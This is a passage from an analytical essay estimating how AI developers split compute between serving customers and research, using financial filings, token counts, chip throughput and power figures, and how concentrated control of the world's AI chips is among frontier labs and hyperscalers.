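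PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, missed by more. Before the filing, it estimated from compute data that Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter was about 44 per cent. Revenue that quarter was $11.555 billion, so direct costs would have been about $6.5 billion. But Anthropic's entire compute bill, including research, was only about $5.6 billion. Direct costs can include things other than compute, such as customer support, but hardly enough to explain the difference. This check needs no inside information. Serving can't cost more than all the compute a company buys, and for the half-year that limit alone rules out a margin much below 45 per cent, unless other direct costs were large.

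The method is so rough here because revenue has outgrown the compute bill. Dividing the cost of serving by total compute spending gives

serving share = (1 − gross margin) × revenue ÷ compute spending.

In 2025 Anthropic's revenue was about two-thirds of its compute spending, so a ten-point error in the margin changed the estimated share by less than seven points. In the first half of 2026 revenue was 1.8 times compute spending, so the same error changes the estimate by 18 points. Margins also go out of date quickly. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue grew 14-fold while compute spending grew less than fourfold.

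The serving share may have fallen from about 40 per cent in 2025 to under a third in 2026. If it did, Anthropic would have spent roughly $2.5 to $3 billion on serving in six months, against $2.7 billion in the whole of 2025, so serving grew fast but research grew faster. Each dollar of serving compute would also have earned at least three times as much revenue as the year before. Cheaper inference, busier machines and better-paying customers could all have contributed to that increase. So could a difference in definitions, since the 40 per cent margin came from press reports and may have included costs that the filing puts elsewhere. I would trust the 2026 figure more and treat the apparent decline with caution.

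### Costs that the method misplaces

Free users are the largest source of error in estimating OpenAI's split. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $8 billion or more on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users, from which Sevilla and colleagues infer that 40 to 50 per cent went to free users. They think OpenAI counted the cost of free use as marketing in at least one set of figures, which a company can reasonably do, because its reported sales and marketing expense for the first half of 2025 was otherwise implausibly high. An analyst who saw only the cost of serving paying users would calculate a margin of 66 per cent and a serving share of 35 per cent. Including free users raises the serving share to 51 per cent. Anthropic's estimate also depends on whether its figure includes free users, though probably less, since customers who pay by usage provided 79 per cent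 of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Payments to cloud companies push the estimate the other way. OpenAI has been paying Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue. Ordinary accounting rules would count this as a direct cost, but it buys no computing, so Sevilla and colleagues leave it out. If the reported 33 per cent margin already accounted for this payment, $2.6 billion of the estimated $8.8 billion spent on inference would be Microsoft's share of revenue, and the serving share would drop from 51 to 43 per cent. Anthropic makes more than 40 per cent of its sales through cloud marketplaces and doesn't disclose what it pays each cloud company, so outsiders can't make the same correction to its figures.

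Some inference never enters the developer's accounts. OpenAI's $1.8 billion of inference for 2024, like the count of its machines, presumably leaves out Microsoft's part, according to Epoch AI. According to Dina, Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in its revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company spends $30 on computing and passes $20 to the developer, the developer records $20 of revenue and no cost. Its margin rises and the estimate of its own computing is still correct, but the estimate leaves out $30 worth of inference on its model.

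Differences in the price of capacity also affect the estimate. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense jumped to $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company had bought $5 billion of short-term compute, priced well above its long-term contracts. Suppose short-term capacity costs twice as much per chip-hour, and a third of the long-term capacity still serves customers. If all the short-term capacity also served customers, serving would account for 67 per cent of spending but only 56 per cent of chip-hours. If it all went to research, those shares would be 16 and 22 per cent. The higher price therefore distorts the share by several points, but how Anthropic used the extra capacity matters far more. Without knowing that use, we can't apply the first-half split to the rest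 of 2026.

Expense and use can also differ because Anthropic contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that starts paying for an aircraft on delivery, however many seats it fills. If a fifth of the first-half bill had paid for idle machines that the company counted under research, a 30 per cent serving share of spending would be nearly 38 per cent of the computing actually in use. Comparing one year's compute expense with the next will also get harder. Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services and record the cost as capacity became available, but it now increasingly leases equipment directly, which accountants treat more like an investment. Spending is also growing quickly. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the 2023 total at $433 million, less than Anthropic now spends in a week.

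### Inference inside the research budget

Even perfect accounts would give only the serving share. The hypothetical laboratory described earlier used 25 of its 60 research units for rollouts, which are also inference. If Anthropic's research had the same mix and serving took 30 per cent of its compute, inference as a whole would take almost 60 per cent (30 + 70 × 25 ÷ 60). That mix is invented, so the result shows only how far total inference could exceed the serving share.

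Anthropic has begun to publish a little about how it uses its research compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that laboratories report how they allocate compute. For the week of 13 to 20 July, the company estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12 per cent of its research compute and safety work about 6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research was at least two-thirds of all compute, AI-driven work took at least 8 per cent of the company's total. Not all of that is inference that can be added to the serving share, since AI agents doing research also start training runs and experiments. A figure for inference across all research compute would be more useful here than these percentages.

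### The case for disclosing tokens

Anthropic's filing and its November amendment don't report how many tokens its models processed for customers. Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct a project on AI disclosure, argue that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, should ask for this number along with revenue and cost per token. They also want Anthropic to disclose how much of its contracted capacity has been delivered and is in use.

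Strauss and O'Reilly cite oil and gas as a precedent. Producers already have to report how much they extract, their average price and their average production cost, all under common definitions. Strauss and O'Reilly want a common definition of a token as well, so that investors can compare developers. The other big gap they see is Anthropic's undisclosed dealings with the cloud companies that finance it, supply it and sell its models. They think existing rules can largely deal with that gap, but that token reporting needs a new standard for the AI industry.

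The proposal is meant to help investors tell whether all this computing capacity will pay for itself. Disclosing token counts would also help anyone trying to measure inference, because a count doesn't change when a company moves free users into its marketing budget or overpays for a few months of extra chips. A single total would still be hard to interpret, because the amount of computing behind each token probably differs a lot between models. Anthropic charges $10 for a million output tokens from its Sonnet 5.5 model and $50 for a million from Fable 5.1, according to Sacra, though prices are an imperfect guide to cost. Separate counts for each model would be much better. The proposal also covers only tokens processed for customers, so it would leave out the laboratory's own agents and rollouts unless the standard asked for those too.

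## Estimating the split from token counts and chip speeds

Some companies publish how many tokens their models process but keep their computing costs private. An analyst can use the token count, the model's size and the chip's speed to estimate how much hardware is needed, without knowing prices or margins. The weak points of the estimate are the model's size and the chips' utilisation, which outsiders usually have to guess.

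A model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process a token and 6N to train on one. The hardware needed for inference is therefore

chips = tokens per second × 2N ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation).

A service that processes one quadrillion (10^15) tokens a month handles 386 million tokens a second. With a model of 50 billion active parameters, about the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each token takes 100 billion FLOP, so the service needs 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second. An H100 peaks at just under 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 10 per cent utilisation, the service needs about 390,000 H100s.

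A utilisation figure needs to state which peak it refers to, because mixing up the 8-bit and 16-bit peaks can easily put an estimate off by a factor of two. H100-equivalents are based on the 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit peak, so 10 per cent of the 16-bit peak is only 5 per cent of the 8-bit peak.

### The published counts

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has disclosed more than most. It told investors in mid-2026 that its models were processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion two years earlier (Alphabet, 2026). Google's APIs alone handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter, up from 7 billion a year before, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's API averaged 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, according to *State of AI*, a study published by the venture capital firm a16z. OpenRouter,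 a service that passes requests on to many model providers, handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026).

The Chinese figures are larger but inconsistent. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June. A Korean-language article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), reports more than 140 trillion a day in August. Epoch AI cites the newsletter Exponential View's worldwide estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter.

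The last column below applies the same 50 billion parameters and 10 per cent utilisation to everyone.

| Whose tokens | Tokens a month | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 (a16z) | 0.26 quadrillion | 100,000 |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 (OpenRouter) | 1.1 quadrillion | 420,000 |
| Google's APIs, third quarter of 2026 (Rijo) | 1.4 quadrillion | 540,000 |
| All of Google, mid-2026 (Alphabet) | 3.2 quadrillion | 1.25 million |
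| China, lower figure (Xinhua) | 4.2 quadrillion | 1.6 million |
| China, higher figure (TechNode) | 15 quadrillion | 5.9 million |
| World, published May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 13 quadrillion | 5.2 million |

Adding up the rows would count some tokens twice, because OpenRouter's tokens run on other companies' machines and Google's total presumably includes its APIs. The higher Chinese figure is larger than the world figure published a month earlier. Growth may explain part of the difference, but the two counts probably also use different definitions.

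China's token counts can be checked against its published computing capacity. According to Xinhua, the country had 2,185 exaFLOP per second (about 2.2 × 10^21) of AI computing capacity at the end of June. If that is a 16-bit figure, as is common in Chinese statistics, it equals about 2.2 million H100s. The higher token count would need 5.9 million for inference alone. So either the average token takes much less computing than assumed in the table, or the chips run well above 10 per cent of their peak speed, or many of the tokens come from machines abroad. The lower count would need 1.6 million H100s, which fits within the capacity but leaves little for training.

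Xinhua also gives a utilisation rate of 71.4 per cent for the country's computing facilities, but using it in the formula would be a mistake because it almost certainly describes how much capacity is switched on or rented out. A chip can be rented and busy all day while achieving a tenth of its peak speed. Using 71.4 per cent would reduce the estimate in the first example from 390,000 H100s to 55,000.

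Token counts also overstate how fast computing use has grown. If the assumptions are held fixed, Google's needs would have risen 330-fold in two years, from fewer than 4,000 H100s to 1.25 million. But Alphabet says it cut the cost of serving Gemini, its main family of models, by 78 per cent in 2025. If that means cost per token, Google could serve about 4.5 times as many tokens for the same money at the end of the year as at the start.

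### Some tokens cost far more than others

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and caches intermediate results for each one. In the second, called decoding, it generates the output one token at a time, reading from the cache at every step.

The 2N rule covers the arithmetic done with the model's parameters. It leaves out attention, in which the model compares each token with the text before it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the fuller formula:

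FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × attention width × context length.

The second term is small for short texts but grows as texts get longer. Epoch AI modelled how fast the world's newest Nvidia chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The chips could process about 180 billion tokens a second, counting both input and output, if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could process only about 65 billion, so the average token in a long request takes nearly three times as much chip time.

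Caching reduces the compute needed, above all for agents, which send their instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step. If the provider still has the cache from the previous step, the model doesn't need to process the old text again. In October 2026 the average agentic request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human request, and 99 per cent of the agents' tokens were input.

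If 80 per cent of an agent's input is cached, as Epoch AI assumes for coding, then of every 1,000 tokens, 792 are cached input, 198 are new input and 10 are output. Only the last two groups, 208 tokens in total, need the full 2N, so the estimate falls from 390,000 H100s to about 81,000.

That is probably too low, because the cache takes up memory and the model still has to read it. On OpenRouter, new input costs users nearly 8 times as much as cached input, and output costs 28 times as much. Weighted by these prices, the 1,000 tokens cost a third as much as 1,000 tokens of new input, which implies about 130,000 H100s. Prices are an imperfect guide to computing, especially when they average over many models. Still, an analyst should check whether a token count includes cached input before using it, since this can change the result by a factor of three to five.

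### Why utilisation is so low

Output tokens cost more than input tokens mainly because of the time chips spend moving data. In Epoch AI's worked example, Kimi K2.6 runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Its trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so reading them all takes 0.87 milliseconds. The chips must read them again for each new token, but one reading can serve many users at once, so providers process requests in batches.

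For a batch of B requests, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI calculates roughly these times at peak speed:

arithmetic = 1.5 × B milliseconds

moving data = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

With 100 requests, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and moving the data takes 919, so the chips' arithmetic units are idle about five-sixths of the time, even if the provider uses gaps in decoding one batch to read the input of the next. The two times become equal at about 870 requests, or about 130 with 25,000 tokens of input. Beyond that point, a bigger batch only slows down each user's reply.

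Like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 is a sparse model, with only 32 billion parameters active per token. A busy rack still has to read nearly all of the model's one trillion parameters, because different users' tokens use different ones. Sparsity therefore saves a lot of arithmetic but less data movement, so keeping the chips busy takes larger batches. The formula takes the active parameter count, because entering DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full 1.6 trillion instead of its 49 billion would overstate the chips needed 33-fold.

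Providers can use some of the idle time for speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises overall output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, the previous version, to see how real systems compare with its calculations. In the best fit, chips reached 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their peak memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. A public service will usually do worse than a benchmark because its requests vary in length and it needs spare machines for busy hours.

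Epoch AI's fitted model implies that, with 8,000 tokens of input per request, the newest Nvidia chips could process all the world's tokens using about 3 per cent of their capacity, or roughly 230,000 H100-equivalents. The table above gives 5.2 million H100-equivalents for the same tokens, about 23 times as many.

Judging by OpenAI's fleet, 230,000 seems far too low. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used around half of its computing that year for serving. Idle or half-empty machines probably explain a good part of the gap, though OpenAI's models may also be much larger than Kimi, and it generates images and video as well. Even the 10 per cent rule may be too generous for OpenAI. By that rule, its whole API needed only 100,000 H100s in October 2025, and ChatGPT would have to account for nearly all the rest of its serving.

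### The case for an even split

The FLOP formulas also allow a comparison between serving and training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* began with what looked like a coincidence at OpenAI in early 2024. The company was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year, while a typical large model trained on about 10 trillion. If one model did all the work, the totals were

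serving: 36 trillion × 2N = 72 trillion × N

training: 10 trillion × 6N = 60 trillion × N.

Serving's share was 55 per cent. However, Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* shows that the daily figure, from a post by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, was 100 billion words, not tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that makes 49 trillion tokens a year and a serving share of 62 per cent. Counting users' input would raise the share further. The two totals were still much closer than one might expect, which Epoch AI explained by the same trade-off between training and inference that underlies its projection for 2030.

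Suppose a model's performance depends on T^a × I^b, where T is training compute, I is the compute used to serve users, and a and b measure how much each one helps. A developer wants to reach a given performance with the smallest T + I. If it increases training by 1 per cent, it can cut inference by about a/b per cent without any loss of performance. The change costs 0.01 × T and saves 0.01 × (a/b) × I. As long as the saving is larger than the cost, the developer should keep shifting compute towards training, and if the cost is larger it should shift the other way. At the cheapest mix the two are equal, so

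T/I = a/b.

If training and inference compute improve performance equally, each should get half the budget. If ten times as much training compute would cut the inference compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 100, training should get two-thirds. Epoch AI checks this second case with a budget of 300 units. Starting from 150 each, the developer can raise training by 26 per cent and cut inference by 37 per cent with no change in performance, and the total falls to 283. Starting from 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same percentage changes raise the total to 315.

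The ratio of training to inference compute doesn't depend on the number of users. If demand doubles, the developer's inference bill doubles at first, but training a better model that needs less compute per answer then becomes worthwhile.

Epoch AI takes the sizes of a and b from a 2023 survey of techniques by Villalobos and Atkinson. One technique is to train a smaller model on more data than usual. It can save up to 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of inference compute in exchange for 1.2 more of training compute, which would put training's share at 37 per cent. Another is to generate many answers and pick the best. If checking the answers takes little compute, 6 orders of magnitude more inference can replace 3 of training, and training's share would be 67 per cent. The other techniques with figures fall in between. These are the widest tradeoffs the survey found, and a developer's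 actual tradeoffs may differ, but none of them comes close to the tenfold difference between a and b that would make one use of compute far larger than the other.

The historical case supports the theory less than it appears to, because it compares serving with a single final training run. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Counting all research, serving's share that year was roughly a quarter to a third. The theory can still work if T covers all research, since experiments also improve performance. But the value of a then becomes very hard to measure, because what a laboratory learns from an experiment also helps its later models and sometimes its competitors.

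Growth also complicates the comparison, because developers pay for research before they serve the resulting model. Suppose a developer spends as much on research each year as it will spend on serving the next year, and serving triples every year. Spending on research and serving is equal for each generation of models, but serving gets only 25 per cent of the compute in any given year. That is close to OpenAI's share in 2024 and to Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, which was under a third. OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 fits less well, since the company was still growing very fast.

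The theory fits all these cases because it only makes shares below about 10 per cent or above 90 per cent unlikely. Z.ai's share is 5 per cent, but other people pay for much of the inference on its open-weight models.

### Long reasoning, reinforcement learning and research

Reasoning models seem to shift the balance towards inference, because they use more tokens per answer and can need less training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training matches an older model that needed $200 million of pre-training.

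If T counted only the final run, this would move the split far from parity. But the same essay cites projections that OpenAI's overall spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025 despite any savings on the final run, partly because the new methods took so much experimentation.

Epoch AI also expected final runs to start growing again. Post-training used so little compute that developers could increase it, by one estimate tenfold every four months, without adding much to the total. Once it is a large part of the total, further increases require a larger training budget. The theory also gives a reason to expect a limit to the shift towards inference. Longer reasoning brings diminishing returns on many tasks, and attention makes each additional token take more compute. As answers get longer, b falls and the most efficient mix moves back towards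 training.

Reinforcement learning has a different effect. Rollouts improve the model, so they belong in T, but producing them is inference. Suppose generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, so that inference is a quarter of the arithmetic. If generation runs at 5 per cent utilisation and training at 30 per cent, generation takes twice as much chip time as training (2 ÷ 5 against 6 ÷ 30), or two-thirds of the total. Discarded rollouts would raise that share further. A laboratory could therefore divide its computing evenly between serving and research, as the theory suggests, and still spend far more than half of its chip time on inference. If rollouts took 25 of every 60 units of research, as in the hypothetical laboratory, inference would take 71 per cent of all chip time.

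Researchers also use models as assistants. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* that researchers at OpenAI each use about $600 worth of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000. If OpenAI had 5,000 researchers, which is probably too high, their use would cost $1.1 billion a year, or about 2 per cent of the $50 billion it committed to spend on compute in 2026. At Google, internal developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day in mid-2026, or about 3 per cent of the company's total.

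These shares are small, but they may have grown quickly. Alphabet said token use in its developer tools was doubling every few weeks. Five more doublings would bring it to 96 trillion tokens a day, nearly as many as all of Google's models were processing at the time. Google's later API figures don't cover internal tools, so they can't show whether this happened.

### A range for the world

Token counts alone can't show what share of the world's AI compute goes to inference. Depending on utilisation, they imply that serving language models takes between 230,000 and 5.2 million H100-equivalents, and larger models would need more. They also leave out recommenders and most other kinds of AI. A better approach is to start with the chips in operation, divide them among groups of users, and apply an inference share to each group. The table does this for the end of 2025.

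| Assumption | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in operation, in H100-equivalents | 16 million | 16 million | Epoch AI, with three months between sale and use |
| Chips used by five frontier developers | 6.1 million | 6.1 million | Sum of Epoch AI's median estimates |
| Serving, as a share of those developers' computing | 35% | 55% | About 50% at OpenAI and 40% at Anthropic in 2025 |
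| Inference, as a share of their research compute | 25% | 50% | A guess, allowing for rollouts, synthetic data and agents |
| Inference, as a share of all other AI computing | 50% | 80% | Old figures from Google and Meta, widened |

The old figures are Google's three-fifths of machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021 and the 65 per cent that Meta reported for a language model in 2022, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite. The calculation also assumes that a developer's share of spending equals its share of chip time, that the three developers without usable accounts resemble OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no operational chips are idle.

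In the low case, the five developers use 2.1 million H100-equivalents for serving and 1 million for inference within research, while everyone else uses 5 million for inference. That makes 8.1 million out of 16 million, or about 50 per cent. In the high case, the three amounts are 3.4, 1.4 and 7.9 million, and inference's share is 79 per cent. Inference therefore probably took between half and four-fifths of the world's AI chip time at the end of 2025. The share would be lower if measured in FLOP, as it was for the hypothetical laboratory.

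The range hardly changes if we assume a longer delay between a chip's sale and its use, which would leave 12 million chips in operation. The largest uncertainty is the share of compute that recommenders, cloud customers and smaller developers use for inference. Raising that share by ten percentage points adds about six points to the world's share, while the same increase at the frontier developers adds only two or three.

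The five developers' own serving took 13 to 21 per cent of the world's AI chip time. Cloud companies may have used up to another 5 per cent, or 0.8 million H100-equivalents, to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. The combined total is between 2 and 4 million H100-equivalents. The token method gives 5.2 million for all language models if nothing was cached, and about 1.7 million if every service cached as heavily as the coding agents. The two approaches roughly agree, but this is partly luck, because the assumed 10 per cent utilisation is only a convenient round number.

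Extending the estimate to late 2026 from token counts would be risky. Epoch AI found that its measures of demand were growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity to meet it was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand would rise from 5.2 million to 52 million in a year and capacity from 16 million to 54 million, leaving almost nothing for training or recommenders. It is more likely that each token will keep taking less compute, as ordinary use moves to smaller models and more input comes from caches. Demand may also not be growing tenfold everywhere, since traffic through Google's APIs grew about 4.5-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

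## Measuring who controls the computing capacity

Several companies can claim to control the same chip, because one may own it while another rents it and decides what runs on it. At a data centre under construction in New Mexico, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) explains that in deals like this, the developer is usually buying reserved chips, network bandwidth and storage rather than a building.

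A company that pays for chips doesn't always fully control them. When Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic pays for the computing but may not be able to move those chips to its own research. Large owners also rent from smaller ones. Microsoft almost certainly provided 72 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

Measured concentration depends on whether computing capacity is counted by owner or by user. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Five frontier developers used about 38 per cent of the chips in operation. The two percentages can't be added, because OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work on machines that hyperscalers own. Hyperscalers know who their customers are and can cut them off, but the customers choose which models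 to run.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total computing capacity over several years. It reported this capacity as power, which reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert this into a number of chips, Epoch AI has to work out what the figure covers and which chips draw the power.

The figure most likely refers to IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI allows a 10 per cent chance that the figure also includes cooling and other building loads, and for that case divides it by between 1.1 and 1.7. After also allowing for rounding and for mistakes in OpenAI's number, Epoch AI arrives at a median estimate of 1,950 megawatts.

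OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia had been selling about three months earlier. By the end of 2025, that gives roughly three chips of the H100's generation for every two of the newer Blackwell generation. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts once its share of the server and network is included. A GB200, a common Blackwell chip, draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s. The mix therefore provides

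(3 × 1 + 2 × 2.53) ÷ (3 × 1,450 + 2 × 2,090) watts ≈ 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

Multiplying by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.84 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's full model has a median of 1.74 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The median is a little lower than 1.84 million, probably because the model includes some A100s, an older chip that needs more power for the same speed.

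The estimate depends heavily on the chip mix, since the same power would run 1.34 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100 and 2.36 million if every chip were a GB200. If the 1.9 gigawatts were the power of whole buildings, the total would be just over 1 million, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low.

Epoch AI checks the result against OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending rose throughout the year, so the rate in late December was well above the average. If it grew smoothly, it had reached about $24.4 billion a year by then. Epoch AI's median from this method is 1.64 million H100-equivalents (1.14 to 2.41 million), which implies a price of about $1.70 an hour for each:

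$24.4 billion ÷ (8,760 hours × $1.70) ≈ 1.64 million.

Using the total for 2025 instead of the December rate would give only 1.1 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100-equivalents and the power method gives 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions.

The spending method will be harder to use for 2026, because some developers now pay far more than others for each unit of compute. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents if they are Blackwells. That is about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, more than two and a half times the rate implied for OpenAI in 2025.

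### Anthropic's total is less certain

Epoch AI starts its estimate of Anthropic's capacity from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI had an interest in how it compared with its rival, Epoch AI uses a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably drew a little over half of that power. They provide about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 977 for the Nvidia chips and Google TPUs that Anthropic uses. The average across all the chips is 865 per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.72 million.

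The capacity of known sites is fairly consistent with this total. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a Mississippi campus that Anthropic probably uses had about 200,000. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

Anthropic's spending suggests that it has less capacity than Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents. The company reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which implies a rate of about $10.8 billion a year by the end of December. At OpenAI's $1.70 an hour, that buys 720,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. At the same spending rate, 1.19 million would require a price of only about $1.03 an hour. The higher figure is possible, since Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips and spending may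 have jumped late in the year. Still, the estimate seems more likely to be too high than too low.

Anthropic's total already includes the machines on which cloud companies run its models for their own customers, because Anthropic pays for them. They make up roughly a tenth of its total. OpenAI's total excludes the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. These amount to at most about 0.4 million H100-equivalents, or 3 per cent of the world's operating compute. In its May 2026 essay, Epoch AI allowed up to 5 per cent because it added such machines to both companies' totals.

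### Dividing Google's and Meta's chips

Google and Meta own their chips, but their frontier labs share them with the rest of the company. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. Its own TPUs made up three-quarters of that capacity. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, just over a tenth of the world's total.

These ownership figures are estimates too. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the hyperscalers, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. The hyperscalers' combined share is therefore probably more reliable than the share of any one company.

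Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. That half doesn't all go to outsiders, because it includes businesses' use of Gemini, which Google DeepMind develops. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half:

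3.42 million × (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%) ≈ 1.6 million.

Both percentages are largely guesses. Gemini probably sells less to businesses than Claude or OpenAI's models do, which limits the first. The evidence for the second includes the nearly $17 billion Alphabet spent in 2025 on a category that is mainly shared AI research, close to OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40 per cent of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because if the cloud business takes half and training takes 40 per cent, only 10 per cent is left for Google's advertising, search and translation systems and for consumer use of Gemini. Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, is wide enough to accommodate much of this disagreement.

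Meta's computing capacity is hard to divide between frontier AI and recommender systems, and Epoch AI calls its own split "vibe-sy". Epoch AI assigns Meta's frontier division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, about 52 per cent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Meta had running, plus some rented machines, for a total of about 1 million.

Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. This doesn't establish that recommenders received most of the AI spending, because some of the capital spending had nothing to do with AI. For example, 70 per cent of the total could have gone to AI and 51 per cent to the core business. If the core business absorbed all the non-AI spending, only 21 per cent of the total would be left for recommenders, which is 30 per cent of the AI spending.

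### Less than half of the world's compute

SpaceXAI's
 computing capacity is much easier to measure because most of the company's chips were at two sites near Memphis that its parent company, SpaceX, describes in public filings. Based on its current model, Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has 635,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 615,000 it published in September.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
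|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | A guessed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | A guessed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX's filings and satellite images |

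The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which gives the 38 per cent above. If chips take six months instead of three to go into service, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running instead of 16 million. The longer delay also reduces the number of chips that Google and Meta had running, so the five developers' total falls to about 5.7 million, or 47 per cent. With 16 million in operation, the share would exceed half only if several of the estimates were much too low.

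Subtracting the five developers' compute leaves almost 10 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's figures, Google and Meta use about 1.6 million of these for other internal work. No one has published a breakdown of the remaining 8 million or so, which is half of the world's operating compute. Epoch AI suggests that its users include smaller language-model companies, people running open-weight models, and firms that use AI for images, sound, biology and robotics. Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI work must also be part of this remainder. Chinese developers must be too, because Epoch AI's count of users covers only American companies so far.

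Hyperscalers own many of these machines, so a government would know whom to ask. But it couldn't tell from ownership data what share of the 8 million runs capable language models and what share selects advertisements. This is a bigger gap for oversight than the uncertainty about DeepMind or Meta.

### If two companies keep growing faster than everyone else

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18 per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's May essay considers what would happen if two companies with 20 per cent quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled. Their share after t years would be

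20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t.

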